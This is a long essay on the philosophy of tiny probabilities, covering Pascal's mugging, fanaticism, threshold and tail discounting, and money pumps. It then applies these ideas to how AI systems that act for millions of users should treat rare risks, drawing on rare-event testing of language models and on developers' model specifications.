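The best-known example of this strange advice is *Pascal's mugging*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009 after Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had discussed the idea informally. In the version in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a little money. Suppose you don't believe him and put the chance that he is telling the truth at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the number of days by that chance gives an average gain of 100 happy days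 for handing over the money. If you think the chance is even lower, he can make up for it by promising more days.

The trick fails if your trust falls at least as fast as his promises grow, so that a promise ten times as large seems at most a tenth as likely to be kept. It also fails if the value you place on happy days has a limit. Without such a limit, he wins if you think there is some fixed chance, however small, that he could keep any promise he makes.

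The same problem can arise in charitable giving. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, imagines a donor who can either save a thousand lives for certain or fund research into a mythical substance. The research has a 1-in-10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives, which is a billion lives on average. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore fund the research, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

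Philosophers call a view *fanatical* if it favours such long shots however small the chance. More precisely, fanaticism is the view that for every finite good x and every probability p above zero, there is a finite good y such that a probability p of getting y, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting x for certain. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) also defines a version for harms, in which any chance of harm, however small, is worse than a given certain harm if the possible harm is large enough. Someone who accepts this version would choose 1,000 years of misery for certain over a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently longer period of misery.

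Expected utility theory is fanatical unless there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be. The common defence that it gives the best results in the long run fails for extreme long shots. In Kosonen's example, Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. Heads means astronomically many happy planets, and tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. The coin is so biased that the chance of getting even one heads in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex, a number with more digits than the observable universe has atoms. An expected-utility maximiser would accept every time, so humanity would almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

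Infinite prizes make fanaticism harder to defend. Given a few widely accepted assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Barrett argues that fanatics would then have to spend their lives looking for slight differences in how likely each action is to bring about something infinitely good. Every prize in the St Petersburg game is finite, yet a fanatic must consider the game better than any prize it could pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that an offer of the game has infinite expected value even if there is only a tiny chance that the offer is genuine.

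To avoid fanaticism, we only have to hold that some probabilities are small enough to ignore. We can do that and still pay $10 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident.

### Where to draw the line

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes that we treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, and then maximise expected utility as usual. This is threshold discounting, which Monton called Nicolausian discounting after Nicholas Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in a 1714 letter. Monton's main argument is that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly and almost certainly end up poor and close to death.

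A rule for ignoring tiny probabilities needs a cut-off. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, because he thought reasonable people ignore that possibility. The philosopher Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason, according to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks that people can reasonably choose different cut-offs. With his figure, only about the first 50 tosses of the St Petersburg game count, so the game is worth about 50 dollars if the prizes start at 2 dollars.

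Buffon's argument is weaker than it looks. A man of 56 may ignore the chance of dying today because he can't do much about it, not because it is too small to matter. If a cheap pill removed the risk, he might well take it.

Whether it makes sense to refuse the precaution depends on the choice of cut-off. A 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident is right at Buffon's cut-off, but it is 14 times Condorcet's and 200 billion times Monton's. Anyone who used either of the lower cut-offs would have to count the accident in full and would pay the 10 dollars.

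Barrett doesn't think defenders of the rule need to settle on a number. They can say that some probabilities are clearly negligible and others clearly aren't, with hard cases in between. That is enough to reject the mugger's offer, but it leaves open whether 1 in 10,000 is negligible.

### Splitting one risk into many

The simplest version of threshold discounting has an obvious flaw, because its result depends on how finely we describe an event. Suppose a driver has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious crash and ignores anything less likely than 1 in a million. The crash is likely enough to count if we treat it as a single event. But if we divide it into 10,000 equally likely versions, according to where and when it happens, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the driver ignores them all and therefore ignores the whole risk of a crash.

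Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that anyone who ignores improbable possibilities will always get results that depend on how they divide the possibilities. For example, a perfectly sharp dart will certainly hit some point on the board, but it has zero probability of hitting any particular one. Someone who treats each point as a separate possibility would therefore ignore all of them.

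One reply is to count outcomes as the same if they are equally good or bad. All the equally bad crashes then form a single outcome, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. But crashes still count as different outcomes if one is even slightly worse than another. A crash on the way home may be slightly less bad than one on the way out, because the driver got to enjoy the evening first.

The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes grouping outcomes that are roughly as good as each other, for example within a factor of ten. Without such a limit, a huge prize could count only because it was grouped with a trivial one. Suppose we ignore probabilities below one in a million, and a gamble offers a 1-in-1.5-million chance of 10 million points and an equal chance of 1 point. Neither prize is likely enough to count on its own. If we group them, they become a 1.3-in-a-million chance of about 5 million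 points on average, which is above the cut-off and worth more than 6 points.

The post acknowledges that this repair can't handle every case. A gamble might offer two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last. No two prizes are close enough in value to group, so a person who ignores probabilities below one in a million ignores them all and judges the gamble worthless, even though it is certain to pay something.

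Threshold discounting also conflicts with the principle that a chance of a prize is better than no chance. If the chance is below the cut-off, the rule ranks the two equally. Defenders can fix this case by using ignored outcomes to break ties. But a person who follows the revised rule would accept the chance only if it were free, and wouldn't pay even a cent for it.

### Cutting off the tails

*Tail discounting* handles the crash better. This method ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, removes the worst ones as long as their combined probability is below the cut-off, does the same with the best ones, and calculates the expected value of what remains. The 10,000 versions of the crash sit together at the bottom of the driver's list, so the driver ignores only about the ten worst, and the crash keeps almost all of its weight.

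The drawback is that unrelated events can determine whether a risk counts. Suppose a person's cut-off is 1 in 1,000 and the worst thing that could happen to them this year is the 1-in-10,000 accident, so they ignore it. Then they learn that they have a 1-in-500 chance of dying from an illness, which would be worse. The illness now fills the worst 1 in 1,000 of possible results, so the accident counts in full and they should buy the precaution. It would be strange for an unrelated diagnosis to change their mind about the accident.

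Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that most real long shots slightly change the probability of an outcome that was already moderately likely. Your candidate usually has a moderate chance of winning before you vote, and your vote raises that chance very slightly. Someone who works to prevent human extinction might reduce its probability from 50% to just under 50%. These outcomes are not improbable, so tail discounting does not remove them. The expected benefit still depends on the tiny change in probability multiplied by the enormous stakes, as it does for a fanatic.

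A further repair is to look only at the difference each option makes. The person with the illness would first compare what happens with and without the precaution. The illness is equally likely either way, so it cancels out. That leaves a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing an accident, which they ignore as before. Barrett is inclined to accept this version, which he calls *difference-making discounting*.

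### Preferences that run in a circle

Difference-making discounting solves the problem of unrelated events but can send people round in circles. In Barrett's example, the cut-off is 5%, which is absurdly high but keeps the arithmetic simple. There are three options:

- *Cold* pays a million dollars for sure.
- *Medium* pays 50 dollars for sure, plus a 95% chance of a million.
- *Hot* pays 100 dollars for sure, plus a 90% chance of a million.

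Someone who starts with Cold will pay a small fee to switch to Medium, because they see a sure gain of 50 dollars and ignore the 5% chance of losing the million. For the same reason, they will then pay to switch from Medium to Hot. But if they compare Hot with Cold, the chance of the million differs by 10 percentage points, which is too large to ignore, so they pay a third fee to return to Cold, where they started.

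Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that every precise version of the rule either gives fanatical advice of its own, as tail discounting does about voting, or leads to circular preferences. According to Cibinel, letting the cut-off vary with the situation still leaves one of these problems.

Tarsney proves a related result that applies beyond threshold discounting. Suppose you will receive one of 100 tickets at random, each worth 101 points. Someone offers to add 1 point to every ticket and then take 101 points from the first. This gives you a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 100. If you ignore 1% changes in probability, you accept. They then make the same offer for the second ticket, the third, and so on. After 100 trades, every ticket has gained 100 points and lost 101, so you are certain to get 100 points instead of the original 101,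 even though you considered every trade an improvement.

The same argument works for any cut-off, given enough tickets. So nobody can consistently prefer a sure improvement to every small enough shift in probability, unless they reject a principle as basic as preferring a sure 101 points to a sure 100.

This objection is much more serious for someone who uses Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 than for someone who follows Monton. Tarsney notes that someone who ignores differences below 1 in 10¹⁵ need never go round a circle of fewer than 10¹⁵ trades, which would take over 30 million years at one trade a second. With Buffon's cut-off, 10,000 trades are enough, and at the same rate they would take less than three hours.

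Tarsney doesn't conclude that we should be fanatics. He thinks people who dislike fanaticism should hold that we needn't have a preference in every such case. A person with no settled view about the trades could accept most of them, each time committing to rank the new tickets at least as high as the old ones. They would refuse the hundredth offer because they prefer the original tickets to the final ones.

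This prevents a certain loss, but the result is unattractive. After 99 trades, 99 of the tickets are worth 99 points and one is worth 200, so the person will almost certainly get less than the 101 points they started with. Tarsney accepts that someone who went this far might be unreasonable, but he doesn't think they would obviously be irrational.

### Paying for a box that was free

Tail discounting avoids circular preferences, but people who use it can still pay for something they could have had for free, a kind of exploitation philosophers call a *money pump*. Kosonen argues that one such pump is a difficult challenge for every version of threshold discounting, and Barrett gives a simple example.

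Imagine two boxes, Safe and Risky, and a person who ignores chances of 5% or less. There is a 10% chance that both boxes are winners. If they are, Safe contains 1,000 dollars, and Risky is equally likely to contain a million dollars or nothing. If they are losers, Safe contains 10 dollars and Risky contains 20.

The overall chance of winning the million is 5%, so the person ignores it and values Risky at no more than 20 dollars. Safe is worth 109 dollars on average, so they pay a small fee for it even though they can have Risky for free. Then they find out whether the boxes are winners. If they are, Risky has a 50% chance of containing a million dollars, and that chance is too large to ignore. If they aren't, Risky contains 20 dollars and Safe only 10. Either way, the person pays a second fee to swap Safe for Risky.

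Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the person can wait until they know whether the boxes are winners and then take either for free. They foresee that they will then choose Risky, which they now consider worse. So they pay to take Safe now, although waiting would have cost nothing.

They could avoid the loss by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. But then, when the time comes, they would sometimes have to turn down a box that they now prefer. For example, if they stick to a plan to take Safe and the boxes are winners, they have to settle for 1,000 dollars instead of a 50% chance of a million.

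Barrett replies that fanatics fall for a worse money pump. Suppose a fanatic has a ticket for the St Petersburg game. For a small fee, someone offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game in which every prize is a dollar higher. The fanatic accepts, and then learns what the new ticket has won. The prize is finite, and the fanatic values an unplayed St Petersburg game above any finite amount, so they will pay any price to get the old ticket back.

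Barrett thinks this pump is more troubling because the loss has no limit. However, it requires a game with infinitely many possible prizes, while the pump against threshold discounting requires only two boxes. Neither pump is likely to cost anybody money at Monton's cut-off, but someone could build the boxes if the cut-off were 1 in 10,000.

### A chain of attractive trades

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must either be fanatical or accept one of two unattractive alternatives. The difficulties therefore don't come from a badly designed rule.

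In their example, you are about to die when God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. That seems an excellent trade, so you accept. He offers another on the same terms: ten times as many years, with the chance reduced by 0.1% of its current value. After n trades, you have a chance of 0.999ⁿ of getting 10ⁿ years:

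| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

You can respond to the chain in three ways. You can accept every trade and conclude that the last ticket is better than the first. Then you are a fanatic, and you prefer an almost certain death to a guaranteed year of life. You can refuse a trade at some point, which Beckstead and Thomas call *timidity*. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which means rejecting transitivity, the principle that a series of improvements is an improvement overall.

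The general proof doesn't depend on the numbers 0.1% and ten. A theory is timid if, for every percentage cut in the chance of winning, however slight, there is some ticket for which no finite prize would make up for the cut. If a theory isn't timid, there is some percentage cut that a large enough prize always makes up for, whatever ticket you hold. Starting from a sure thing, you can repeat that cut, each time with a large enough prize, until the chance of winning falls below any given probability above zero. By transitivity, the final ticket is better than the sure thing. The same prize at the given probability, which is slightly higher, would be better still. The theory is therefore fanatical, meaning that for every probability above zero, there is a prize that beats the sure thing.

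Threshold discounting is timid. Someone with Buffon's cut-off accepts the first 9,205 trades and refuses the next one, even if the devil multiplies the prize by a trillion instead of ten. By then they have traded a certain year of life for a chance of about 1 in 10,000, so they still end up with a long shot.

Barrett answers that the cut-off is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but that doesn't prove that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, no single trade seems to make the chance negligible, although the first chance clearly isn't negligible and the last one clearly is. This explains why every trade looks good on its own. But the person still has to stop somewhere, and whichever trade they refuse will look very similar to the one they just accepted.

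The orthodox way to be timid is to put a limit on value instead of ignoring small probabilities. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested that 20 million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than 10 million, because 10 million will satisfy all their desires. If the total value of happy years is also limited, the devil's later offers add almost nothing and we can turn them down.

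A limit on value is less plausible for other people's lives, since the billionth person matters as much as the first. It can also lead to bizarre choices. Barrett imagines that the world almost certainly contains 10 billion happy people, with a 1-in-10¹⁸ chance that you are the only person who exists. You must choose between adding 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the other people exist and adding one happy life if you are alone. If 10 billion lives already bring the world close enough to the limit, the limit implies that you should choose the one life, even though you are almost certainly not alone.

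A limit on how bad an outcome can be doesn't justify refusing the precaution either. If the limit is so low that avoiding a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident is never worth 10 dollars, then no accident can be as bad as losing 100,000 dollars. Someone who thinks this accident would be as bad as losing 5 million dollars can't use that defence.

### Ancient Egypt and the case for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. His *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) lists four problems with rejecting it. Two of them came up earlier, in the chain of trades and the boxes. People who reject fanaticism turn down attractive trades, and they often fail to rank gambles as they know they would if they learned more. They may also have to react absurdly strongly to tiny differences in probability.

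The remaining cost is that their moral choices depend on events they can't affect, such as how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Suppose a person would rather save one life for sure than take a 20% chance of saving 1,000. (Barrett uses 20% to keep the example short, but the argument works for any probability.) They don't know how many good lives there were in some remote place. Five numbers are equally likely, and the long shot happens to succeed only if the number is zero:

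| | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total if they save one life for sure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total if they take the long shot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both options give equal chances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 good lives in total. They differ only in the remaining 20% of cases, where the sure thing gives 5 and the long shot gives 1,000. The long shot therefore seems clearly better. But if there were no lives elsewhere, this person would choose the sure thing, so a fact about strangers they can't help has reversed their decision.

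Russell (2021) examines this argument in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, and Barrett explains why it doesn't settle the matter. The argument relies on two principles. First, adding the same background to two options shouldn't change which is better. Second, an option is better if it gives the same chances of better results, and two options are equally good if they give the same chances of the same results. Russell showed that when value has no limit, these principles contradict each other whether or not we are fanatics.

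The proof uses two gambles that share a spinner and a coin. The first pays 2 if the spinner lands on the left. If it lands on the right, the coin decides whether the gamble pays 4, 8, 16 and so on, with each prize half as likely as the one before. The second gamble is the same with left and right reversed. The two gambles offer the same prizes at the same odds, so they are equally good. If we add the first gamble to each, two copies of the first pay 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, while the two different gambles together pay 6, 10, 18, 34 and so on, with the same probabilities. Each prize in the second list is 2 higher, so the second combination is better, even though we added the same gamble to two equally good options.

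Fanatics can reply that the contradiction arises only with infinitely many possible prizes, and keep the first principle for gambles with finitely many. Barrett objects that we can't be sure remote events meet this restriction. If there is any chance that the ancient Egyptians' welfare could have taken infinitely many values, the restricted principle doesn't apply, and fanatics may have to consider ancient Egypt too.

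Difference-making discounting prevents remote events from affecting the decision, but its supporters must choose the sure life even in the case shown in the table, where the long shot gives better chances overall. Barrett is willing to accept this but recognises that others may not be.

People who reject fanaticism have to decide what to do if they might be wrong. Some philosophers recommend treating uncertainty about ethics like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility across the theories we find plausible. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who does this and gives fanaticism any credence will end up acting like a fanatic. Such a person is in much the same position as when facing the mugger, since there is a small chance that fanaticism is correct and the stakes are enormous if it is.

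Barrett is right that fanatics can't claim to be more consistent than their opponents, because each side violates some attractive principle. That leaves intuition as the main reason to reject fanaticism. The intuition is strong when the chance is 1 in 10¹⁸, but much weaker for a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything, especially when removing that risk costs only 10 dollars.

### How human neglect differs from the rule

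Threshold discounters treat equally likely risks alike. If they ignore a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flood, they also ignore a 1-in-10,000 chance of a plane crash, even if they have just seen one on the news. What people neglect depends more on what they have noticed and experienced. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each time someone tries an option, which is 500 times Buffon's cut-off, a person who tries it ten times will usually not see the event and will then choose as if it couldn't happen.

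How a gamble is presented also matters. People seem to ignore a rare prize at the end of a long list, as in the St Petersburg experiments, but overpay for a similar chance when it is offered alone. A fixed probability cut-off would treat both chances the same way.

People also neglect tiny risks when guarding against them wouldn't be fanatical. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death, and that it doesn't seem fanatical to wear a helmet or seat belt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees, but argues that this is because helmets and seat belts require so little sacrifice, while a fanatic would sacrifice any amount. Because of this difference, our reluctance to give up a thousand lives for a mythical substance doesn't give us a reason to run a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster to save 10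 dollars.

Kunreuther's threshold level of concern is the form of human neglect closest to the philosophers' rule of threshold discounting, because it involves a cut-off. But people aren't aware of having this cut-off, and they haven't considered whether they would keep it if 10,000 trades left them with less, or if an illness changed which risks they ignored. The arguments for threshold discounting may give them a reason to adopt the rule, but don't show that they already had that reason when they refused the precaution.

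A person could follow the rule deliberately and ignore every risk below 1 in 5,000, including the ones that frighten them. They would turn down earthquake insurance the week after an earthquake if the chance of another was still below their limit. Most philosophers who defend threshold discounting today would probably think this limit is far too high. But this person's refusal to pay 10 dollars would express a view about risk, and anyone who wanted to change their mind would have to argue against that view.

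## One person's small risk and a system's many decisions

A person who deliberately ignores every risk below 1 in 5,000 has a view about risk that others may want to respect. If an AI system learned that rule from them and applied it for millions of people, the results would be much easier to predict than in a single life.

Suppose a person takes a one-in-a-million risk 20 times a day, perhaps by crossing a road without looking properly. Over 50 years they take it 365,000 times. If the risks are independent, their chance of at least one accident is

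1 − (1 − 0.000001)^365,000 ≈ 31%

More than two-thirds of people with this habit would therefore never have the accident, and many of them would probably think the habit was harmless. A system that takes the same risk ten million times a day would have an average of ten accidents a day. If the risks are independent, it would have a day without an accident about once in 60 years.

The system hasn't made the activity more dangerous. If 500,000 people each took the risk 20 times a day, they would also have about ten accidents a day in total. But each person could prevent only their own small share of those accidents, while the system's designer could prevent nearly all of them by changing one rule. A system that copied people who ignore small risks would also remove the caution of people who exaggerate them.

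The 10-dollar precaution works out similarly. Suppose a system refuses it for a million people, each of whom has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident they consider as bad as losing 5 million dollars. Together they save 10 million dollars, but about 100 of them have the accident, a loss of 500 million dollars by their own valuation. The other 999,900 or so are each 10 dollars better off.

### When one flaw affects every decision

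The 31% figure depends on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that one car in a million has a hidden defect that causes a crash on its first trip. A car that survives that trip doesn't have the defect, so a driver's lifetime risk from it is one in a million, however often they drive the car.

For the system, the average is ten accidents a day whether or not the risks are independent. What changes is how the accidents cluster:

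| Cause of the accidents | Most days | Worst days | Chance of such a day within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bad luck | 4 to 17 accidents | Slightly more | – |
| A flaw that appears on 1 day in 1,000 and spoils 1 decision in 1,000 | None | 10,000 accidents | 31% |
| A flaw that appears on 1 day in a million and spoils every decision | None | 10 million accidents | 0.04% |

Someone who monitored the last system for ten years would have a 99.6% chance of seeing no accidents, even though it causes as many accidents on average as the others. Ten million accidents in one day could also do far more damage than the same number spread over 2,700 years, because hospitals and emergency services could not cope.

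Copies of a language model share the same parameters, so they also share the same flaws. People can make the same mistake together too, for example when a whole town ignores a flood risk after decades without a flood. But some residents usually worry anyway, which gives the town some protection. Identical copies of a model are less likely to differ in this way.

### Estimating failures too rare to see in testing

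ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that scale, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day. Ordinary testing can easily miss a failure this rare. If a developer tests a million representative messages and sees no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 7,500 failures a day.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more efficient test. It pauses a batch of half-written answers at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the failure. It then makes extra copies of answers in rare, worrying groups and drops some from common, harmless ones. Each answer has a weight that corrects for the copying and dropping, so the method gives the right failure probability on average.

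In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling, the technique that might explain why people imagine disasters so often. They deliberately generate unusual outputs, then correct for the bias this introduces. They demonstrated this on a tiny model that writes children's stories, and one of the rare events was a story that is very hard to read.

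Both methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt, but a developer also needs to know which prompts users will send. Dorman and colleagues point to earlier work by Jones and colleagues, who used a small set of test prompts to predict rare failures of Claude models on a much larger set. Such a forecast could be wrong if a prompt that triggers a failure suddenly became popular, because the failures would then happen together.

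### The moral proxy problem

Once a developer can estimate the total harm, it has to decide whether that total should affect how the system makes each choice. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, treats this decision as part of what she calls the *moral proxy problem*. An artificial agent acts on behalf of people, but it is often unclear which ones. It could act for each user and choose as that user would, or it could act for its designer or a regulator, who can see the combined effect of all the choices.

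In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people, and otherwise it will save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many people to choose the first and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

Suppose a designer must choose one rule for a hundred such cases. Always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. The cautious rule seemed reasonable for a single rescue, but over a hundred it will almost certainly save fewer people than the gamble.

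The same thing happens with smaller probabilities. A self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing a stumbling pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it moves over. Many drivers would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such incidents, staying in the lane kills 300 people on average and moving over kills 200.

Users and designers sometimes disagree only because users haven't coordinated. If cars that served only their own users caused traffic jams, for example, everyone could gain from a common setting. In Thoma's cases, though, each car faces the same odds whatever the others do. The designer's rule doesn't improve those odds, so a cautious user who considers only their own decision has no reason to accept it.

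The argument needs more repetitions when the options are closer on average. Thoma also considers a rescue with only a 34% chance of saving three people, which is barely better on average than saving one for certain. After a hundred such rescues, a designer who always gambled would have about a 46% chance of having saved fewer people than one who always took the sure option. It would take roughly 27,000 rescues to bring that chance below 1%.

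The argument also holds only if the risks are independent, as Thoma makes clear. If all hundred of the original rescues depended on the same assumption, the gamble would save either 300 people or nobody. The designer would then face the same choice as one rescuer, with a hundred times as many lives at stake, and could reasonably prefer to save 100 for certain.

Thoma writes about people who are too cautious to maximise expected value, but her reasoning also applies to people who neglect small risks. A designer who looks at a million refusals of the 10-dollar precaution can predict about 100 accidents and would buy the precaution every time. A system acting for each user might refuse it, but only if refusing is the user's considered judgement. Refusing could be the considered judgement of someone who has thought about threshold discounting and accepts it, but not of someone who never noticed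 the risk.

### Is each user entitled to their own attitude?

Users could reply that the total does not concern them, because no single person loses 500 million dollars. They all knew the odds and chose to keep the 10 dollars, including the 100 who have accidents.

Thoma takes this view seriously. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept, and a common liberal principle is that governments and powerful companies shouldn't impose one side's answer. They could instead let users choose their own risk settings. She adds that overruling someone is paternalistic only if the decision was properly theirs.

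If the accident would hurt only the user, the decision is theirs. In the lane example, though, other people could die, and the pedestrian never agreed to the car owner's attitude to risk.

Even cautious people have a reason to prefer the designer's rule in that example. Suppose the 100,000 incidents happen in a population of 10 million, and everyone is equally likely to be a victim. Each person's chance of being killed is 3 in 100,000 if cars stay in their lane and 2 in 100,000 if they move over. For someone who cares only about surviving, moving over is better whether they overweight or underweight small probabilities. Only a person who ignores both chances would lack this reason, and they have no reason to object to either rule.

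The objection is also weaker for risks that people take often. Thoma notes that someone who faces a risky choice many times may have reason to follow expected value even from their own point of view. For example, a person who crosses the road carelessly 20 times a day may feel that no single crossing is worth more care and still be unhappy with a 31% chance of an accident over their life. A system could respect their attitude by asking them about the lifetime risk.

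The objection does succeed for informed users who make a rare decision about a risk to themselves, because the designer's total gives them no reason to change their minds.

Responsibility remains a problem under either approach. If a company lets users set their cars' attitude to risk, it seems unfair to blame the company for the extra deaths. If the company sets it, an owner may have to live with a fatal decision they would never have made. Thoma thinks this makes it harder to say that designers and users share responsibility, since one of them may be able to justify a choice that the other can't.

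### Spreading a risk or concentrating it

A designer who looks at total expected harm still has to decide who bears the risk, and people often care about this even when the total is the same. In *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021) suggest that probability weighting may explain why.

They imagine that exactly one of 100 people must suffer some harm. It could fall on Bob for certain, or a coin toss could decide between Bob and Chloe. David could join them, so that each has a one-third chance, or all 100 people could enter a lottery. Heidari and colleagues measure the *perceived* harm by turning each person's probability into a decision weight and adding up the weights. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve for losses, the totals are:

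| Who bears the risk | Chance for each | Expected number harmed | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Bob and Chloe | 50% | 1 | 0.91 |
| Bob, Chloe and David | 33% | 1 | 1.05 |
| Everyone | 1% | 1 | 3.97 |

The lottery seems about four times as bad as harming Bob for certain, because each of the 100 people exaggerates their 1% chance of being harmed. The coin toss seems least bad because people underweight a 50% chance. Heidari and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a broad class of weighting curves. The policy that minimises perceived harm puts the risk on a small group without making anyone a certain victim.

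With benefits, the aim is to maximize the total perceived benefit. When there is little to give out, a lottery open to everyone does this best, because people also exaggerate a small chance of winning. When there is more, the best policy gives the benefit to some people for certain and enters the rest in a lottery.

Their main real-life example is the American military draft. Men were once liable from 18 to 26 and spent those years not knowing whether the army would call them. The government later called 20-year-olds first, in an order set by a lottery of birthdays, which concentrated the risk on a smaller group each year. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a man who knows at 21 that the army probably won't call him can start a career or a family, which benefits him even if he judges every probability correctly.

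Heidari and colleagues aim to explain policies and don't recommend minimising perceived harm. But they warn that algorithms based on expected value may produce results that are "behaviorally repugnant to people".

Their curve overweights small chances, and the result reverses if people neglect them. When all 100 people give their 1% chance no weight, the perceived harm of the lottery is zero, although one of them will certainly suffer. A system that minimised perceived harm for such people would spread every risk across enough of them that each ignored their share. It could expose ten million users to a one-in-a-million risk of injury each and record no harm, although about ten of them would be injured. Threshold discounting has the same result if a system applies it to each user separately.

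### Developers' rules for their models

AI companies face the moral proxy problem when they write general rules for their models. Anthropic writes that *Claude's Constitution*, its description of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, "directly shapes Claude's behavior" and applies to all the mainline models available to the public. A sentence in such a document about how to treat risk can therefore affect millions of conversations. This puts whoever drafts the sentence in the position of Thoma's designer, even if they tell the model to follow each user's wishes.

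OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. A major revision, which the company announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the rules around five values. One is harm minimisation, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as "respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences" of what a model does. OpenAI sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the model within them.

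This arrangement combines both answers to Thoma's question: the company decides about some dangers for everyone, and users decide about the rest. But whether a rare harm is "foreseeable" depends on whose perspective we take. Nobody would predict a one-in-a-million injury in a particular conversation, but we should expect about ten such injuries over ten million conversations.

Within the boundaries, OpenAI wants its models to help users think without deciding for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that tells the model to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", but warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". For the precaution, this suggests that the model should mention the 1-in-10,000 chance and how bad the accident would be, then let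 the user keep the 10 dollars.

The revision may do less for people other than the user. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects to a level that users can explicitly override. The change may make little practical difference, and the firm boundaries still apply. But side effects can affect people who never chose the risk, and a user's indifference to small chances is a poor reason to put them at risk.

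## Ways to handle the neglect when building a system

Sooner or later, a developer has to decide what the system will do for the person who turned down the 10-dollar precaution. There are five main policies:

- *Copying*: do what the person would do, neglect included.
- *Correcting*: estimate what the person values while allowing for distorted decision weights, then act on the actual probabilities.
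- *Consulting*: estimate values and risk attitudes separately, show the person where their attitudes lead, and keep the attitudes they endorse.
- *Asking differently*: collect better evidence, either with questions that leave risk out or by presenting rare risks in a way people can grasp.
- *Limiting*: restrict severe harms by rule instead of learning how much people mind them.

None of these approaches works well in every case. Correcting the neglect gives the most sensible answer when someone has overlooked a danger to themselves, but it also lets anyone exploit the system by promising a large enough reward. Rules are most useful when other people are at risk, but they are a poor guide to what an individual wants.

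### Copying the person's choices

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes two relationships an AI agent can have with its user. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should take risks as the user would. An *off-the-shelf tool* only has to get good results, so its developer fixes its attitude to risk or offers a small choice of attitudes.

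In one example, Nate and Kate both like a new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The new one doesn't take reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that chose based only on their tastes and the odds would send Kate to the new restaurant and so represent her badly.

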